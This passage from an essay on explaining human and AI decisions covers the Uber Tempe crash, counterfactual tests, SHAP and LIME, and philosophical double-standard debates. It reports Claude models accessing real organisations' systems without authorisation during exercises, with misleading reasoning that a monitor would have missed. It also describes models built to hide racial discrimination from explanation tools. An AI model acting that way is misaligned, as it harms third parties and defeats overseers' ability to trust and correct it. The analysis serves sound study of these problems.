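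*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar distinction for people, who can accurately describe what they considered and still be wrong about why they reached their conclusion. It cites a 2021 choice-blindness experiment that used a brain-computer interface. Participants' reports drew on internal evidence about their decision and on what the researchers told them, and misleading feedback influenced the reports more when the internal evidence was weak. If models work similarly, an accusation like Crane's would distort an agent's account most when the agent has little internal evidence about its decision.

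Crane could have asked the agent whether it had registered that the volume held live data, a narrower question than why it deleted his database. The answer might still have been available when he asked. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts only while a model was reading earlier text, and found that its stored results still contained information about which concept had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that information can remain in a model even if the model can't recognise it as part of its own earlier thinking. None of these experiments tests whether an agent can retrieve such information about a real command it ran in the middle of a long task.

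## Can records and tests replace the decision-maker's own account?

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Investigators could not question the software, but they still worked out what it had done to within a fraction of a second. They needed records to correct much of what Vasquez told them.

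### Six seconds in Tempe

The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an American agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame. Uber gave the agency the data the car had recorded.

The car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted where the object would go. Herzberg was crossing from the car's left, and the software recorded the following about her:

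| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternately | Standing still or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
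| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with steering around her no longer possible; the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; an alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |

Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

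The software kept losing track of Herzberg's movement because Uber had designed it to discard an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. With only one position, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, so that it could check for a false alarm and the driver could take over. It didn't alert the driver when this second began. Once the second had passed, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely.

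Uber also capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed. Braking would take 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum, so the car couldn't have braked that hard before the impact even without the delay.

All this explains why the car didn't brake, without any account from the car. To learn the reasons for the design, investigators had to ask Uber, which said it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. The two companies said that their radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

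These are people's accounts of their own decisions, so an outsider has the usual reasons to be careful with them. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that investigators needed Uber's help because the software was proprietary, while an insider warned a police detective not to trust the company to be completely open.

The log also doesn't show why the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this at one point to her crossing where there was no crosswalk. Elsewhere, it describes software that could recognise pedestrians in such places but didn't predict that they would cross. Software like this usually learns to classify objects from many examples, so there may be no line of code that an engineer could identify as the reason. The log records the label "bicycle" but not which features of the laser data produced it.

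### What the driver said

Vasquez told the emergency operator that a cyclist had "shot out in the street". She told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). About a month later, she told federal investigators that she had been monitoring the tablet that drivers used to communicate with the software. She said her personal phone had been in her purse. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, she also said she had used neither of her phones until she called for help.

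The records contradict most of this. Hulu told police that her personal phone had been streaming the talent show *The Voice* from 9:16 pm to 9:59 pm, and the crash happened at 9:58. Before the drive, a camera inside the car had filmed her putting a phone at the bottom of the centre console. She looked down towards that spot for 34% of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds. The tablet's log shows that she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes. She could have watched it without touching it, but it was higher than where she was looking.

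Even so, the records didn't fully establish what she was looking at, because the phone was outside the camera's view. According to Gizmodo, her lawyers said she was only listening to the show while she checked work messages on another device. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

We can't tell from the records whether Vasquez lied to investigators or misremembered. Footage can also show that someone who is trying to be honest is mistaken. Wired describes another Uber test driver, Adam Caplinger, who reported himself for taking a photo at a red light. His managers then showed him a video in which he went on typing after the car had moved off. He didn't remember doing so.

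When Vasquez said that Herzberg came out of nowhere, she may have been accurately describing what she saw, since she looked up only about a second before the crash. The footage from the front of the car at first seemed to support her, because Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before the impact. Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief said that the collision would have been difficult to avoid because Herzberg "came from the shadows".

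But the camera had made the road look much darker than it was. Four nights later, police had an officer in dark clothes stand near the road with a bicycle. A colleague driving the Volvo could see her from 194 metres before the crash site. He knew what to look for and was driving at only 5 mph, so the test alone doesn't show what Vasquez would have seen. The NTSB also considered the bend and the car's speed, and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

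In interviews, Vasquez and other drivers said that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks while testing the cars, information that was missing from the record of this one trip. It helped the NTSB show that Uber should have expected someone like Herzberg and planned for the software's weakness.

### Replaying a decision

An investigator who has both the software and its log can rerun a decision on the recorded data. To repeat the decision exactly, she needs the same model version, inputs and random choices. For the agent that deleted Crane's database, the inputs would include its hidden instructions, every file it had opened and every reply from other software. If the company has since updated the model, a rerun shows what the new version would do.

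Language models can give different answers to the same request even without deliberate randomness. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same request 1,000 times, set to always pick the most probable next piece of text, and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because computers round off sums, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. The order depended on how many requests the system was handling at once. When the researchers rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

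A bank that wants to be able to replay its decisions must therefore prepare before anyone complains, by keeping old versions of its model and recording much more than each applicant's details and result.

A perfect replay would only repeat the decision. If investigators gave Uber's software the same laser data in the same way, it would classify Herzberg as a bicycle again, and they would know no more about why. They could look at more of the intermediate numbers, but someone would have to work out what those numbers meant.

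### Changing one fact

Changing something and running the software again is more useful. Uber simulated the crash with a later version of its software, which could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Volvo simulated the emergency braking that Uber had switched off, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

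Both companies had an interest in the results, and Volvo's simulation assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, provided some independent support by driving a real Volvo towards a dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. These tests suggest changes that could have saved Herzberg, but they don't show why the old software misclassified her.

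Testing a single fact works well for decisions such as loans, because the bank can easily edit an application. Suppose that software, not Martin, decides on Rosa's loan. After it refuses her, the bank reruns her application with different debts and addresses:

| Share of income spent on debts | Rosa's district | Another district |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Refused | Refused |
| 43% | Refused | Approved |
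| 38% | Approved | Approved |

Rosa spends half her income on debts. If the bank changes only her address in a test, the software still refuses her, so the bank can truthfully tell her that living elsewhere wouldn't have helped. But suppose she pays off enough to bring the figure down to 43% and applies again. The software still refuses her, but this time it would have approved her at a different address. The bank could have found this out in advance only by changing her address and her debt payments together.

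The bank can't test every combination of facts. An application with 20 facts, each with just two possible values, has 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million. Some combinations also make little sense. The software may have data on which branch Rosa uses and where her customers live. If the bank changes her address but not these details, the software's output may still reflect the district she actually lives in.

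Despite these problems, the test can show whether a different address would have changed the decision. Martin couldn't have shown this, because he would have remembered Rosa's first application when the bank gave him the altered one. Software can assess both versions without the first affecting the second. But Rosa can't run the test herself, so she has to trust the bank to choose the right changes and report what it finds.

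### Scoring each factor

Some tools are designed to summarise many such comparisons by scoring how much each feature of an application contributed. One is LIME, which Babic and colleagues criticised for replacing a complicated model with a simple one. Another is SHAP, which uses the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's method for dividing the gains from cooperation.

Suppose the software gives people with low debts a risk score of 0, wherever they live. High debts raise the score to 40 in most places, but to 60 in Rosa's district. Rosa scores 60. How many of those points come from her district?

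We could start with someone who has low debts and lives elsewhere. Moving them to Rosa's district leaves the score at 0, so the district seems to contribute nothing. If we give them high debts first and then move them, the district adds 20 points. Shapley's method averages over both orders, giving the district 10 points and Rosa's debts the other 50, which is the average of 60 and 40.

Each of these calculations is correct, but 0, 10 and 20 points would leave Rosa with very different impressions. A bank that preferred not to discuss her district could choose the method that gives 0. It could also change the scores by comparing her with a different kind of applicant.

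Sebastian Bordt and colleagues make this objection in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). They call a context adversarial when the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. Different tools can give different explanations of the same decision, and there is usually no agreed correct explanation to compare them with. The company explaining the decision can therefore pick the one that suits it.

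A company could also design its model to fool LIME and SHAP. These tools feed the model many altered versions of an application, which often look unlike anything a real person would send. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this difference by building models that discriminated by race on real people's records but used a harmless feature on artificial ones. The tools then reported the harmless feature.

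Even an honest company can't rely on the scores. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that SHAP and some similar methods can do no better than random guessing at certain basic tasks, such as telling whether a small change to a feature would affect the result. The proof applies to models as flexible as ordinary neural networks. The methods may still work well on a particular model, but a user can't tell from the scores whether they do. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly, as in Rosa's table.

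### Keeping track of who decided what

In *Accountability in Computer Systems*, Kroll (2020) looks for accountability elsewhere. He begins with the first Ariane 5 rocket, which took off on 4 June 1996. After 37 seconds, some of the rocket's software tried to store a number in a format that was too small for it. The software crashed on the backup computer and then on the main one, which was running the same calculation. The guidance system received bad data and steered the rocket so far off course that it broke up and destroyed itself. Direct losses were about $370 million.

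The software that crashed was only needed on the ground. Engineers had left it running after take-off in case the launch was briefly delayed, and the inquiry found that nobody had fully analysed that decision. Someone could correctly describe every step of the computer's failure and still miss the unexamined decision behind it.

Kroll therefore argues that accountability requires records of how people created a system as well as how it operated. An overseer can use these records to connect a bad outcome to the people who could have prevented it. Kroll calls this traceability in a later paper, *Outlining Traceability* (2021). Traceability doesn't require the system to explain itself, or anyone to have foreseen every rule it should follow.

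Uber said that managers sometimes checked videos of its test drivers at work, but it kept a record only when they found a violation, so it couldn't document how often they checked. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked a video of Vasquez before the crash. If managers had recorded every check, Uber and everyone else would have known how little the company was supervising her.

Traceability is most informative when a person chose the rule that caused the trouble, as with Uber's one-second delay. Kroll acknowledges that when an AI system works out a rule from examples, the rule doesn't go through the checks that engineers make on rules they write themselves. Records can still show who chose the examples, how they tested the system and who approved it. Rosa might learn from these records that her bank had never compared its software's decisions between districts. That would be a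 good reason to complain about the bank, but she still wouldn't know whether her district had counted against her.

### Reading the calculation itself

Researchers have tried to find the rules a model has learned by studying its internal calculations. This is how they discovered that Claude doesn't add 36 and 59 the way it says it does. Doing the same for everything a model can do has turned out to be much harder.

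On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team would shift from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases monitors of its working models on such tools, but the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

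The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier. The team now judges its methods by whether they help with safety problems in current models, using tasks where researchers can measure success.

A translation of a model's internal activity is itself an account, since one system is describing why another acted. Its advantage is that the system under investigation doesn't choose the words. But the translating system can also confabulate, and a fluent description of a model's hidden doubts is as easy to believe as an equally fluent confession from the model itself.

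### How Anthropic investigated its own models

In September 2026, Anthropic published an attempt to reconstruct its models' reasons by combining most of these methods. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

In July, the company said the models appeared to have believed the systems were simulated, because they regularly wrote this in their reasoning. In September, it admitted it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

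Its researchers looked most closely at Claude Mythos 5. They first tested whether the model could have recognised that it was dealing with real systems. They showed fresh copies of the model the responses it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the responses came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly said so about roughly 1% during the incident. It could evidently recognise the signs, but interpreted them differently in the middle of its task.

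The researchers also returned to various points in the incident and asked the model whether it might be causing real harm. Its answers depended partly on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time normally and 27% when they described the answer as a private note. Anthropic found that the wording of a question could also change the answer, much as the wording of a complaint had affected ChatGPT's apologies.

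The most revealing test was to change the evidence and rerun the model. If it had acted because it thought everything was simulated, then signs that the systems were real should have made it more cautious. Adding such signs at one point in the incident raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the systems might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was real made it stop in most runs. Its belief that everything was simulated may have been part of its reason for acting, but its behaviour depended on that belief much less than its reasoning suggested.

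In another rerun, researchers inserted a reminder to stay within the limits of the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it had already been continuing, a reason the model never gave.

Finally, the researchers examined the model's internal activity with a tool that translates it into text. The model had explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 of its actions. In 44 of these, the tool's output contained some sign that the surroundings were real. Because the tool's output can be fabricated, Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't express.

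From all this, the company concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing and that the model had acted recklessly. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and couldn't identify a single cause in its training. This conclusion is more cautious than July's, although it rests on far more evidence.

Anthropic says it most trusts written reasoning and answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience with them. That is a little surprising, since relying on written reasoning had misled the company in July. The reruns seem to be better evidence about what influenced the model, because they don't require it to know its own reasons or report them honestly. But, as Anthropic acknowledges, most reruns began partway through an incident, so the model may have been continuing an earlier pattern.

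Reruns also changed Anthropic's view of another of the models. The model had stopped on its own after recognising the name of a real company, which looked like good behaviour for a good reason. When researchers restarted it from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When they replaced the company's name with an invented one, it never stopped. The name therefore contributed to its decision, but the original outcome was probably lucky, which even a complete log of a single run could not have shown.

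The investigation also showed that automated monitors can fail when the reasoning they read is misleading. Anthropic tested a monitor that checks models' reasoning for signs of serious recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that no real system was at risk.

Outsiders couldn't have done most of this work, since only Anthropic could rerun some of these models or examine their internal activity. The public depends on Anthropic much as the investigators in Tempe depended on Uber to interpret its data. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to transcripts and employees for its own investigation.

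### Cars that give reasons

Uber's test car could only record labels and predictions. Some newer driving systems also record reasons as they drive. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, described in a 2025 paper of the same name, produces a short explanation along with its planned path. For example, it might write that it is slowing down because a pedestrian is about to cross.

Nvidia's researchers test whether their driving model's explanations match its driving. They convert the planned path into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and check these against what the explanation says the car will do. They reward the model for agreement during training and report that this improved agreement by 37%. They also had another AI model grade the quality of the reasoning.

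The first check would catch a car that accelerates after generating an explanation that it will stop. But the check only compares the action in the explanation with the car's actual action, and doesn't test the reason. If the explanation is that the car is braking for a pedestrian, and the car brakes, it passes even if it would have braked anyway because of a red light behind her. The grader may not notice the problem either, since the pedestrian is in the scene and is a good reason to brake.

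Researchers could test the reason by editing the pedestrian out of the recording and checking whether the car still brakes, then putting her back and turning the light green. Engineers can do this even with a car that produces no explanations. If Waymo kept the data from the night Kit Kat died, it could remove the crouching woman and find out whether she affected when the taxi pulled away.

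## Is it unfair to demand more explanation from machines than from people?

Nobody could test a human driver by rerunning her decisions on edited recordings. If a woman had run over Kit Kat, investigators would have asked her what happened, and often they would have had to take her word for it. Waymo might call it a double standard if investigators accepted a brief explanation about her mirrors but required the company to run such tests on its software.

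Any unfairness in demanding more explanation from machines falls mainly on people rather than on the software. If a strict standard keeps a good system out of use, it harms those the system would have helped, such as patients whose illness it would have detected. Philosophers have argued since 2018 about whether the standard is worth that harm.

### The case against a double standard

In 2018 a House of Lords committee concluded that nobody should use an AI system for decisions that substantially affect people's lives unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of those decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks, which work out their own rules from examples. It also wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent systems, even if they were less accurate.

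Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that human decision-makers don't meet this standard either. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who make decisions are opaque, because they often can't say accurately what led them to decide.
2. We accept their decisions anyway, as long as they give ordinary reasons.
3. AI systems can give reasons of the same kind, and are no more opaque than people.
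4. So we should accept AI systems on the same terms.

They draw some of their evidence for the first premise from the courts. A judge who has settled on a fair outcome may then search for a precedent that can be made to fit. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's opinion of whether a witness was telling the truth, so that part of the judge's thinking usually goes unexamined.

Zerilli and colleagues use "ordinary reasons" to mean what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls explanations from the intentional stance, which describe behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. For example, Mary stayed at home on Saturday because she had spent too much that week and wants to buy a house. A list of what her brain cells were doing would be more complete but much less useful. Zerilli and colleagues think software can offer similar explanations. An insurer's program could tell a driver which facts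 counted against him, or that he would have paid less if he drove less at night.

One proposal is to set the standard according to what is at stake. A parole decision would need regular independent review whether a person or a program makes it, while a program that recommends films might need only a certificate.

One objection is that important human decisions often go through committees, whose members must justify themselves to each other. Zerilli and colleagues reply with a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people who asked to jump the queue for a photocopier succeeded more often if they added "because I have to make copies", which gives no reason for jumping it. Zerilli and colleagues admit that a photocopier queue is different from a parole board, but the study suggests that having to give a reason doesn't guarantee a good one.

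They concede that a double standard would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since regulators should then push it to perform as well as it can. AI has improved enormously since 2018, so it may already meet this condition in some fields. But their argument is a better reason to demand more accuracy from machines than to demand fuller explanations.

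The first premise also looks weaker now, because people in Morris's experiments reported their usual priorities fairly well. The third premise depends on whether a program's ordinary reasons are accurate, and tools such as LIME can produce plausible but inaccurate reasons.

### Faults in the design

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that machines should meet a higher standard in two kinds of situation. The first is a fault in the design. In October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed, killing 189 people. The software that adjusted the aircraft's angle relied on a single sensor. When that sensor failed and sent a false reading, the software pushed the nose down.

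In ordinary terms, the software "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it. That describes the behaviour well enough but leaves out the fact engineers most needed to know, that one broken sensor could bring down the plane.

Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that we sometimes explain people this way too, as when we attribute someone's involuntary shouting of obscenities to a neurological disorder rather than a wish to offend. But we understand the design of most software better than we understand the brain, and can change it more easily. They add that because we choose how software works, we are more responsible for what it does than for what other people do.

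This seems right for accidents, and Uber's one-second braking delay is another example. But if the bank's software is working as intended, a description of its design won't explain why it refused Rosa.

Günther and Kasirzadeh's second situation involves software whose choices we can't explain with ordinary reasons. Suppose a neural network recognises pictures of dogs. It might use a number calculated by multiplying powers and roots of the colour values of certain pixels, and this number might match nothing that people have a word for. On Dennett's view, we can attribute a belief to a system only if doing so helps us predict what it will do. If saying that the network "thinks dogs have four legs" doesn't help us predict which pictures it will accept, we can't explain its choices that way. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we have to explain its design instead.

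But this changes the standard without clearly raising it. A description of the network's layers might satisfy an engineer but explain less to everyone else than a person's ordinary reasons would. For a loan, it would be more natural to conclude that the bank should use other software.

Language models are a harder case because they are so easy to describe in terms of beliefs. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that the systems it broke into were simulated. But Anthropic's reruns suggested that this belief affected its behaviour much less than its reasoning implied, which makes the belief a poor explanation by Dennett's test.

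### Mistakes nobody expects

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill argues that even if AI systems are as transparent as people, it doesn't follow that demanding more explanation from them is unfair. We can put up with not knowing exactly how people decide because the hidden part is much the same in everyone, changes slowly and is fairly safe. But AI systems learn from different data, pursue different goals and change quickly.

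Hill's most dramatic example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined an AI that turns the universe into paper clips because that is how it interprets its instructions. No human manager of a paper clip factory would do this, even if he explained his decisions badly. Discrimination is a more everyday worry. We have learned to look for the ways in which people will go on being racist, but software may discriminate in new ways that nobody is looking for.

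Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. A human driver wouldn't make that mistake, even if she couldn't explain how she recognises traffic lights. Human failings are also familiar, so we have had time to prepare for them. For example, American courts let lawyers challenge each other's rejection of jurors because we know that race might influence it.

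Calling human judgement safe is too generous, given how much harm people have deliberately done to each other. Hill's comparison also depends on the software. A simple credit model that a bank has used unchanged for ten years may be more predictable than the bank's newest loan officer. Hill could accept this, since the standard depends on how stable and safe a decision-maker is, not on whether it is human. If new kinds of people appeared who varied as much as AI systems do, Hill wouldn't trust them with our decisions either.

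The argument supports careful testing more directly than asking for explanations. Hill points out that an AI system's plausible reasons could hide what should alarm us. Someone who fears an unfamiliar mistake should therefore want evidence that doesn't depend on the system's account.

### Living up to a stated reason

So far, both sides have treated an account as a report on the past, but *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) argues that it is also a commitment. If Martin tells Rosa that he refused her a loan because of her debts, he presents himself as someone who cares about debts. People will criticise him if he then lends to somebody who owes more, so he has a motive to behave as he said he would. An account that was false when he gave it can therefore become a good guide to his later decisions.

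If Peters is right, even an invented reason might have some value. If Martin tells Rosa he refused her loan because of her debts, he may feel obliged to lend to her once she has paid them off, even if he really refused her because of her address.

Peters finds support in follow-ups to the card-trick experiments. When researchers asked people to choose between the same two faces again, those who had explained a switched choice kept picking the face they had defended, not the one they had originally preferred. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) asked people to rate political policy statements, then misled some of them about which side they had taken. Many didn't notice, and gave reasons for the opposite view. Their opinions still showed the change a week later, especially among people who had given reasons.

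These experiments show that people stick to a position, but not that a stated reason governs their decisions about new cases, which is what Rosa's neighbours would care about. To test this, researchers would need to give Martin an invented reason for one refusal and see whether he applied it to the next twenty applicants.

Peters also infers that people usually act consistently with the reasons they give, because we seldom hear anyone accused of inconsistency. But someone has to notice an inconsistency before they can object to it, and Rosa and the man Martin approved the next day each see only their own letter. The argument is more convincing for a doctor on a ward, whose colleagues hear her reasons every day and see what she does next. Peters also expects the effect to be strongest where people check each other's decisions.

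Demanding explanations can also do harm. If the governor whom Lord Mansfield advised had felt bound by his own bad reasons, his judgments would have got worse.

Peters contrasts this with a pair of AI systems, one that decides and another that explains the decisions. Suppose the first predicts reoffending from ethnicity, while the second says the first uses age. The explanation can't influence the system that decides, so the explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. A parole officer who gave the same explanation could at least try to use age from then on. Peters worries that people will trust the software's reasons because they assume anyone who gives a reason will try to stick to it.

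### Does this work for a language model?

When a language model explains its own decisions, the same system produces both the decision and the explanation, unlike a pair in which one decides and the other explains. The explanation also becomes part of the text the model uses to generate everything that follows. If a bank's model writes that it refused Rosa because of her debts, and the bank then asks it about another applicant in the same conversation, that sentence can affect the answer.

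The effect may fade quickly, as it did when Anthropic's researchers reminded Claude Mythos 5 to stay within its task. The researchers wrote that reminder, so a model's own statements might have more or less influence.

The model normally retains nothing it wrote once a conversation ends. If a bank starts a new conversation for each applicant, it is as if it hired a new loan officer to write each letter without seeing the earlier ones. The model could give a thousand applicants incompatible reasons, and none of those reasons would affect its next decision.

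The bank could change this by saving the model's explanations and adding them to later conversations. It could also retrain the model to decide in line with them. Nvidia already does something like this when it rewards its driving model for actions that match its explanations. With enough training, "I refuse people whose debts are too high" might become true of a model that originally made it up.

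That would meet Peters's main condition, that the explanation can change later decisions. But the bank would choose which explanations to keep, and it could quietly drop any that proved expensive. The bank would also need to check that an explanation was worth living up to before training the model on it, or it would repeat the problem with Mansfield's governor. And criticism, which Peters thinks keeps people to their word, would have to reach the bank. Rosa can shame Martin by quoting his letter back to him, but if she quotes the model's letter back to the model, she will probably get an apology that commits nobody to anything unless the bank acts on it.

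The commitment is therefore more useful if the bank makes it. The bank could promise to refuse applicants only for debts above a certain level, and let an auditor check a year of decisions against that promise.

### Which decisions need explaining?

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, thinks the need for an explanation comes from the decision and the harm it might do, so it is a mistake to ask how much explanation to demand from machines in general. He asks his daughter why she hit her brother, because she hurt him, but he doesn't mind if she can't say why she suddenly started dancing. It would be odd to demand that children in general be explicable, and Robbins thinks it is equally odd to demand this of AI.

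Under this principle, a lot of software does not have to provide explanations. When a bank's program flags a card payment as suspicious, the customer can confirm that she made it. Robbins would judge a program that checks emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest by its accuracy alone. According to figures he cites, it recognised cardiac arrest 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average.

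Robbins is stricter than the House of Lords about decisions that do need explaining, such as loans. He would bar systems that learn their own rules from making these decisions, even if engineers could explain the results. He argues that an explanation is useful only if somebody can tell whether its reasons are acceptable, and that if we already know which reasons are acceptable, we can write them into an ordinary program and don't need a system that learns.

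That last step is hasty, because Martin's bank may know that debts and income are acceptable reasons and addresses aren't, without knowing how much a debt should count for someone whose income varies monthly. A system could learn this from past loans while using only the approved facts. Someone would still have to check the result, because an acceptable reason can conceal an unfair weight, as it did when people chose a police chief.

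Robbins also assumes that the emergency program can't make matters worse, because an operator who misses a cardiac arrest would have missed it anyway. In a footnote he mentions a colleague's worry that operators might stop listening for the signs themselves.

### When accurate software leads to worse decisions

*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) centers on that worry. Buijsman argues against Alex London, among others, who claimed in 2019 that preferring explainable systems to accurate ones would leave some patients undiagnosed. Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that only results matter, but points out that in high-stakes work a person usually stands between the software and the result.

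In one experiment he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They gave an answer, saw the answer of an AI system that was right 86% of the time, and could then change their own. Their final answers were right 53.9% of the time, slightly less often than those of a group with no AI (55.5%). When they disagreed with the system, they usually kept their original answer.

Some people trust software too much. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. The recruiters with the more accurate system spent less time on each candidate, apparently because it seemed to need less checking.

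Buijsman thinks explanations would help people decide when to follow the software, but his evidence is mixed. In most experiments, the usual kinds of explanation, such as scores for each factor, made little or no difference. He suggests they failed because they did little to help people understand the system. Explanations designed for a particular task have worked better in a few studies. In one from 2024, people solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave some only answers and others answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on it more, and continued to do so after it became less accurate.

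None of this is a special rule for machines. Martin could also agree too readily with a brilliant colleague who never explained herself. Buijsman concedes, too, that if an opaque system leads to better decisions in spite of these problems, his argument from results gives no reason to reject it. (He has separate arguments from people's right to contest decisions and plan their lives.)

His practical advice is to use the software for a different task. One hospital system suggests tests that would help determine whether a patient has sepsis, and the doctor then uses the results to explain the diagnosis. An insurance company lets software approve straightforward claims and sends the rest to an employee, who assesses them without the software's help. Customers don't need an explanation when their claim is approved, and if it is rejected they can ask the employee who made the decision.

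Rosa's bank could copy the insurer by letting software approve loans but never refuse them. Martin would then have to explain every refusal himself. His explanations might still be wrong, for the same reasons other people's are. He would also know that the software hadn't approved any of the applicants he reviewed, which could make him more suspicious of all of them.

### How well people think they understand a judge

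Part of the demand for explanations from machines may come from overconfidence about people. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, asked about 1,200 Americans, in three experiments, how well they understood a certain kind of decision. Some rated their understanding straight away, on a scale from 1 to 7. Others first had to explain in detail how the decision-maker reached its decision. These were the average ratings:

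| Decision | Who decides | Rated at once | Rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a defendant reoffend? | Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| | Algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| How good is this applicant's video interview? | Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| | Algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Does this scan show disease? | Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| | Algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People were at first much more confident that they understood the human than the algorithm, but most of that gap disappeared when they had to explain the decisions. Bonezzi and colleagues think we imagine how we would decide and assume that another person does the same. In a further experiment, people's ratings of how well they understood their own way of judging a defendant correlated more strongly with their ratings for a judge (0.76) than with those for an algorithm (0.48). In another, having to explain a radiologist's diagnosis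 lowered people's ratings of their understanding by 1.06 points, but by only 0.36 if they had first described how they differed from the radiologist.

Some of this confidence may be justified. After trying to explain both kinds of decision, people still rated their understanding of the recruiter 0.8 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm. Morris's observers also learned a fair amount about strangers' priorities by watching a hundred of their choices. And a person may know which facts a judge should consider without being able to describe how the judge combines them, which is what participants in the experiment were asked to describe.

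The results support Zerilli and colleagues' suspicion that we are harder on machines partly because we overestimate how well we understand people. They don't weaken the arguments about broken sensors or unfamiliar mistakes, which would be just as strong if everybody knew how little they understood judges.

People seem willing to give up explanations for better results when they have to choose. In the seven studies reported in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues found that their 2,475 participants wanted AI decisions to be understandable, especially when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when participants had to trade this against accuracy, they put accuracy first in those same conditions. This fits London's view of medicine better than the House of Lords committee's. However,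 a survey of the general public mostly records what people want before anything has gone wrong, and someone who has just been refused a kidney by a system might answer differently.

### Scale, copies and evidence

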